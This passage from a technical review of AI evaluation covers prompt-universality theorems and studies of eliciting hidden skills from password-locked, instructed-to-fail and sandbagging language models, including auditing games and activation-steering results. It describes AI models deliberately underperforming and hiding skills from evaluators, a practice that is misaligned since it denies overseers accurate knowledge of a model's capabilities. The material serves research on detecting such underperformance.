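The proof relies on assumptions that do not hold for ordinary language models. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand. They assume exact arithmetic and "hardmax" attention, in which a token attends only to the positions with the highest score. The transformer must also be able to write out as many intermediate steps as the program requires.

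Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, dispense with designed weights. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth function when given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt stores the function's values y₁, y₂, … at sample points x₁, x₂, …, and the transformer approximates its value at a new point x by a weighted average:

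f(x) ≈ (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each weight wᵢ is larger the closer xᵢ is to x. If the prompt stores the temperature at noon and at two o'clock, the transformer can average them to estimate the temperature at one o'clock. It can thus solve nearby problems that are not in the prompt without having learned anything in training. Averaging would not help it decide whether a number is prime, because neighboring numbers can have unrelated answers.

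The approach also needs many more prompt vectors when inputs vary in many ways. For the smoothest functions the theorem covers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors if inputs vary along one dimension and 64 times as many if they vary along ten. In practice, learned prefixes have done far less with random networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used GPT-2 with random weights as a control, and the prefixes learned for that model barely beat always guessing the most common label.

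### Whether the theories conflict

The two sets of theorems are mostly about different questions. Petrov and colleagues take a trained model as given and ask what a prefix can make it do. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights first, so that the model can run any program it later receives. Several other universality results, including those in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), also rely on specially built transformers. Hsu and Lai point out that training isn't guaranteed to produce such weights.

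Petrov and colleagues prove a result of this kind themselves by building a transformer in which a single learned vector can set the response to every possible one-token input. The vector is a lookup table from which the transformer only reads the relevant entry. They regard this as compatible with the limits they describe because the transformer needs no new attention pattern. In a transfer test, this would be answer leakage.

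Yu and colleagues' result comes closer to a real conflict with Qiu and colleagues' theorem. They prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers to a given accuracy using text prompts of limited length. They reconcile the two results by noting that Qiu and colleagues use a specially constructed transformer. But their own result covers every transformer of the type they define, however it is constructed, so other differences probably matter more. Their transformers use ordinary softmax attention, which always spreads some attention over the whole text, and must output the answer directly. Qiu and colleagues' transformer uses hardmax attention and writes out its working, from which a separate program extracts the answer.

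Softmax attention may also limit the useful length of a written method. Yu and colleagues show that if a prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model's output hardly depends on the question. The model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token.

Neither side shows that a current language model can follow every method, or that it can follow only methods from its training. A trained model can perform some basic operations, and the way to combine them can come from the prompt rather than the model. The prefix for sorting and then adding one supplied a way to combine two tasks from training, and the addition prompt supplied one for copying and adding digits.

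### Following a method and supplying it

On one view, a model has a skill if it can do the task by following a method written in the prompt. Codex carried out long additions correctly on numbers it had never seen, without help from any other part of the system. Harding and Sharadin's account supports this view, since on that account Codex would count as able to add. But the view also implies that Qiu and colleagues' transformer has every computable skill, including skills for which nobody has yet discovered a method.

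On the other view, a model has the skill only if it can also supply the method. One objection is that most people learned long addition from a teacher, and they can still add. But a person remembers the method after the lesson, while a model with fixed weights loses it once the prompt is removed. Similarly, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that learning from examples in a prompt fits a mathematical definition of learning, but that the model does not store what it observes. De Wynter's experiments also suggest that this kind of learning is not robust.

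An evaluator can settle much of this dispute by specifying who will use the model. The relevant score for Codex on 19-digit sums is 90.5% if the user can supply the method for long addition, but closer to 9.5% if the user doesn't know it. In the notation C(M, D, P), the two users have different sets of permitted prompts, P.

A user who knows no method can still get GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24, but would need the interpreter, the note-taking system and a series of puzzles. The 99% score is a fair estimate of accuracy for someone with that set-up, while 10% or 19% is fair for someone who only asks for the solution to one puzzle.

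Evaluators of dangerous skills have another reason to consider users who have the method as well as those who lack it. One expert could write or discover a prompt that thousands of others then copy, so the second view gives too low an estimate once a prompt is public. The first view can give too high an estimate if knowledge in the prompt is counted as the model's own. If a person could follow the same text unaided, the model may add speed and scale but not the essential knowledge.

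### Checks for a supplied method

The most direct check is to have the model write a procedure from a description of the task, without example answers or the discovered prompt. The experimenter then puts that procedure in the prompt, without changing it, and tests the model on the same held-out problems. If the procedure works as well as the discovered prompt, the model already had the method, and the search only led the model to use it.

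A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks the method. If one in 20 of the model's procedures works, a single request will fail 95% of the time, but 50 independent requests will produce at least one working procedure about 92% of the time. The experimenter should use a selection set to choose among the 50. If none works but the model succeeds with the discovered prompt, the prompt probably supplied the method.

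Shortening the prompt in stages can show which parts the model needs. A full addition algorithm could become an outline, then the words "use column addition", and finally "work step by step". If the score holds when only the name of the method remains, the rest must come from the model. If the score falls when a particular step is removed, the model may have lacked that step, or the shorter prompt may have misled it. Codex did extremely badly with a terse layout of intermediate steps, and much better when Zhou and colleagues added a few details. They suspect that the terse layout steered Codex away from memorized answers but did not make the rules clear.

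An experimenter can test whether a prompt's instructions matter at all by replacing the words about the task while keeping the examples and the answer format. De Wynter did this with four models on nine tasks, such as checking a route through a maze, by replacing the instructions with random words. When the prompt contained many worked examples, the random-word versions scored close to the originals or matched them. The instructions therefore contributed little in those cases, although the examples could still have conveyed a method. If the score falls, the instructions contributed something, but perhaps only the name of the task.

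Zhou and colleagues' deliberate mistakes can be used to test whether a model follows the method in its examples. A model that repeats a consistent mistake from the examples is using their method, while one that still answers correctly is relying on something it already knew. Harder or differently distributed problems are also a useful test, because a correct algorithm still works on them if the model carries it out properly. In de Wynter's experiments, accuracy fell as the test problems became less like the examples, especially with step-by-step prompts and prompts from an automatic search. This suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the examples than on a general method.

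As with models that write prompts, a useful check is to give the prompt to a weaker model that cannot otherwise do the task. If the weaker model succeeds on new problems, the prompt probably contains most of the method. A failure is harder to interpret, because the weaker model may lack a skill the prompt relies on or may lose track of a long procedure. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they gave smaller models notes from larger ones. A saved program would be a clearer test, since the weaker model would only have to copy it and insert the four numbers.

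These checks can also prevent an evaluator from underestimating a model. Claude found and reused a systematic method on the equations, which raised its score to nearly 100%, so its 14% on the Game of 24 may mean that it didn't try writing a program, not that it couldn't. Asking it directly for a program that solves the Game of 24 would help to show whether it can write one.

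## Testing the method on models whose skill is known

Controls for answer patterns and supplied methods can explain a particular gain, but they don't measure how often the transfer test misses a skill or detects one that is absent. Measuring those errors requires models whose skill is already known, just as doctors assess a blood test on patients whose illness they have already confirmed another way. A BERT with random weights has no stored facts, so it can serve as a model known to lack the skill. Researchers know of only a few natural cases of models that have a skill without showing it, so they make artificial ones.

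### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The password contains no information about how to solve the problems, so the good answers must come from the model. The skill is latent to anyone who doesn't know the password, and its size is the difference between the model's scores with and without it.

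The researchers count a model as having a skill only if some prompt brings out the skill without supplying it. When the skill is translating single French words, they would allow a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Their main method was fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) on a small number of demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. They used 50% of each task's problems for building the models, 30% for recovering the skill and 20% for scoring.

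| Task | Problems in total | Model with the skill | Model it imitates without the password | Recovery from good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly complete, from a handful |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly complete, from a handful |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Fast at first, but well short of complete |
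| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Nearly complete, from several hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because each answer is only a letter, which conveys less information and is easier to memorize.

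Recovery also carried over to kinds of problems that the demonstrations didn't include. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, fully restored performance on the others. On MMLU, the result varied with the subject. The researchers also locked one model on both code and mathematics, and demonstrations of either skill usually restored performance on both. Recovery carried over even in models that had a separate password for each area.

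### Where recovery fell short

Fine-tuning the locked model on reference explanations left a large gap on the task of explaining errors in code. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers instead fine-tuned it on answers from the strong model that it imitates when given the password. The reference explanations were good, but the locked model could not reproduce them well.

Poor demonstrations also limited recovery. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level. But they often stayed far below their level with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. This matters when a model's skill exceeds that of the people testing it, since nobody could then write good demonstrations.

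The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, they ran 50 rounds, each time training the model on the best 64 of its 640 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining errors, provided the locked model was right often enough at the start. It did worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely produced a correct solution.

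If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a round of 640 attempts has about a 53% chance of containing no correct answer, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. A prompt search that relies on scores has the same problem, because when every candidate prompt scores zero, the scores don't show which ones are closer to working.

### Why recovery from a few examples points to existing skill

One solution to a programming problem cannot teach a model to solve hundreds of different problems. If a model can solve them after seeing that solution, it must already have had most of the skill. The argument is even stronger when mathematics demonstrations restore coding skill.

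This test is weaker for narrow skills. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, three worked sums taught a method for adding much longer numbers. A prompt with few examples could still have taught the model the skill, unless the skill is too broad for those examples to convey.

Greenblatt and colleagues also ran a control in which the demonstrations were answers from the weaker model. The locked model was already imitating that model, yet correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training can apparently unlock some of a model's skill regardless of what the training data contains. The effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, so it doesn't explain the main results, but it is a reason to include such a control.

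Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden skill with a much smaller change. Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted its internal activity along one direction in each of a few layers, using the same settings for every question. Across eleven password-locked models, this closed 94–101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on held-out questions, while adjustments in random directions closed none of it. A few fixed settings cannot contain the answers to unseen questions. However, the researchers found the settings by comparing the model's activity with and without the password, which an ordinary evaluator could not do.

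Fine-tuning can restore a password-locked model's skill without revealing a prompt that unlocks it. At least one such prompt is known to exist for a password-locked model, but successful fine-tuning doesn't show that one exists for an ordinary model. Training on enough data can also create a skill, so the fewer examples fine-tuning takes, the better the evidence that the skill was latent.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

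*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with hidden skills. According to Le and colleagues' summary, both prompting and fine-tuning could recover skills, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested four of that study's models, all based on Mistral. Two are password-locked, and two are hardened versions, trained further to make them harder to unlock. The researchers tried one prompt type that gives five worked examples and another that supplies the first words of the model's answer, committing it to answer correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

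| Model | Five worked examples | First words supplied | Fine-tuning (better of two kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| Locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| Hardened, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Hardened, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 |

Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so at least one prompt brought out substantial skill in three of the four models. Trying only worked examples would have missed the skill in the hardened base model. In the fourth model, neither prompt did much better than guessing. The researchers' method, which adjusts selected components of the model, reached 39.2%, so the model had some skill that the prompts did not reveal.

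In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four ordinary models to answer wrongly and then tried to recover their MMLU scores. Worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27.3% to 73.0%, higher than the 63.6% it reached with fine-tuning on four demonstrations. Worked examples raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy only from 16.5% to 20.0%, although fine-tuning raised it to 74.5%. They lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68.1%. On GPT-OSS-20B, worked examples raised accuracy by four points and fine-tuning raised it by 15.

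Prompting alone was therefore the better method on some models and nearly useless on others, with no obvious way to predict which. The prompts were standard ones, so a good search for prompts might recover the skill more often. Fine-tuning was also unreliable. On Qwen3-32B, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs.

### A test with the evaluators kept in the dark

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored at least ten points higher on some task when given a password. The other three had no such password.

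The evaluators first had 160 person-hours without fine-tuning. They relied mainly on prompts, including worked examples and 16 general instructions, and classified only one model correctly. They cleared Cedar and suspected all three ordinary models. Cedar had gained less from the prompts than some ordinary models did, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an ordinary model's score. With fine-tuning and another 80 hours, they identified Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

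Fine-tuning on one demonstration recovered the full hidden skill of both models, although the evaluators ran out of time to try it on Oak's hidden skill, solving security puzzles. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak gained about 35 points, much more than the 13 points its password unlocks, so the gain overstated how much skill had been hidden.

Ordinary models also improved. One gained ten points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The "new" games were therefore the same problem, and the demonstration had already shown the answer. The researchers also trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation, which can inflate small gains.

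The ten-point gain is a false alarm if the test is meant to catch deliberate underperformance, but it may be a correct result if the test is meant to find latent skill. Experimenters can confirm a hidden skill by entering the password, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a large trained model lacks a skill. A small model trained from scratch on data that exclude the skill would be a cleaner negative case.

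### What a failure to transfer can mean

A search may find no transferable prompt because the model lacks the skill, but Taylor and colleagues found that transfer can also fail when the model has it. Training Cedar on one science demonstration raised its scores by 17 points on security puzzles and by 41 on noughts and crosses. Training Oak on reasoning problems did not improve its score on security puzzles, although it had the skill to solve more of them, so judging Oak by transfer between tasks would have made it look incapable.

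A weak search can miss a prompt that would bring out a skill. To check for this, an evaluator can make a password-locked version of a similar model and run the same search on it. If the search can't bring out a skill known to be there, its failure on the model of interest is only weak evidence that the skill is absent. Changing the search method may help more than searching longer. For example, GPT-3.5 found better instructions for a small Llama model than that model found for itself.

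If the winning prompt did well on the search problems but badly on new ones, a likely cause is too few examples. If it did badly on both, either the search was weak or the skill is absent.

**Different problems may need different help.** A model with a separate password for each branch of mathematics is skilled in all of them, but the algebra password doesn't reveal its skill at geometry. An ordinary model might need a diagram described in words for geometry and a reminder to check signs for algebra. In either case, the evaluator can search for prompts separately for each kind of problem or use a frozen prompt writer, as long as neither uses the test answers.

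### Four outcomes and a worked update

The result of a transfer test and the truth about the model can combine in four ways.

| Skill | Transfer | Outcome | How an error could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Found | Correct detection | No error about the skill, though its size may be wrong |
| Present | Not found | Missed skill | Weak search, too few examples, or problems that need different help |
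| Absent | Found | False alarm | Leaked answers, patterns in the data, a supplied method, or luck |
| Absent | Not found | Correct negative | No error, though the result alone can't distinguish this case from a missed skill |

How much a result should change an evaluator's view depends on how common the two errors are. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate such rates from ten models (five in a practice round and five in the main one) and a single team of evaluators, so the rates below are assumptions.

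Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain skill. The test finds transfer in 60% of models with the skill and 10% of models without it. Of 100 such models, 30 have the skill, and the test detects it in 18 and misses it in 12. Of the 70 without it, the test gives 7 false alarms and 63 correct negatives.

A positive result puts the model among the 25 with transfer, 18 of which have the skill, so the estimated chance that it has the skill rises from 30% to 72%. A negative result puts it among the other 75, 12 of which have the skill, so the estimate falls to 16%. That is about half the original estimate, but it may still be too high if the skill is dangerous.

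The next table varies the assumed rates, with the starting estimate still at 30%.

| Transfer found when skill is present | Transfer found when skill is absent | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |

Improving the search mainly makes negative results more informative, while improving the controls mainly helps with positive ones. If a search finds only a fifth of hidden skills, its failure to find one barely lowers the estimated probability that the model has it.

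Repeating a test helps only if the new attempt can fail for different reasons. With the original rates, two independent negative results would lower the estimate to about 8%. But if the same search method misses a skill twice because of the same weakness, the second failure provides almost no new evidence.

Measuring the rates takes many models. One-demonstration fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill in both of the main round's locked models, but with only two models, the 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate is 22%. Eleven successes out of 11 would raise that limit to 76%, and raising it to 95% would take 59 out of 59. These figures assume the models are independent, but Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B.

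### Do artificially hidden skills resemble ordinary ones?

A password-locked model may follow a simple rule of answering well when the password is present and badly when it is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that skills in ordinary models may stay hidden for other reasons and depend on context in more complicated ways. The strong behavior in their models may also be unusually easy to recover because they trained that behavior specifically for the task, while an ordinary model may never have practiced the task in that form.

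Another concern is that fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, which further fine-tuning can easily undo. To test this, they trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also consider their models a poor fit for testing prompting methods, since they made no special effort to make the models resist prompting. A prompt might unlock these models more easily than models whose locks are harder to bypass, so a detection rate measured on these models could be too high.

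It could also be too low for ordinary latent skills. With a strict password, a prompt that is nearly right may work no better than one that is completely wrong. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gradually adjusted a locked model's internal activity. Its accuracy stayed low until the adjustment passed a threshold, then rose sharply. By contrast, many different instructions partly brought out PaLM 2-L's skill at school mathematics, so a search could improve on them step by step.

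Taylor and colleagues expect that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide to underperform by reasoning about their situation, because a reasoning model could adapt to the test. But a reasoning model may also be easier to catch, since its reasoning could be visible in its output. Their tasks all had clear right answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work such as research.

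Le and colleagues found that three kinds of artificially hidden skill each need a different adjustment to unlock: those in password-locked models, in models instructed to fail, and in models trained by reinforcement learning to underperform. A method that works on every password-locked model may therefore miss skills hidden for other reasons. Evaluators should measure the transfer test's error rates separately on several kinds of hidden skill, including some where the model only needs a clearer instruction or room to write out its working.
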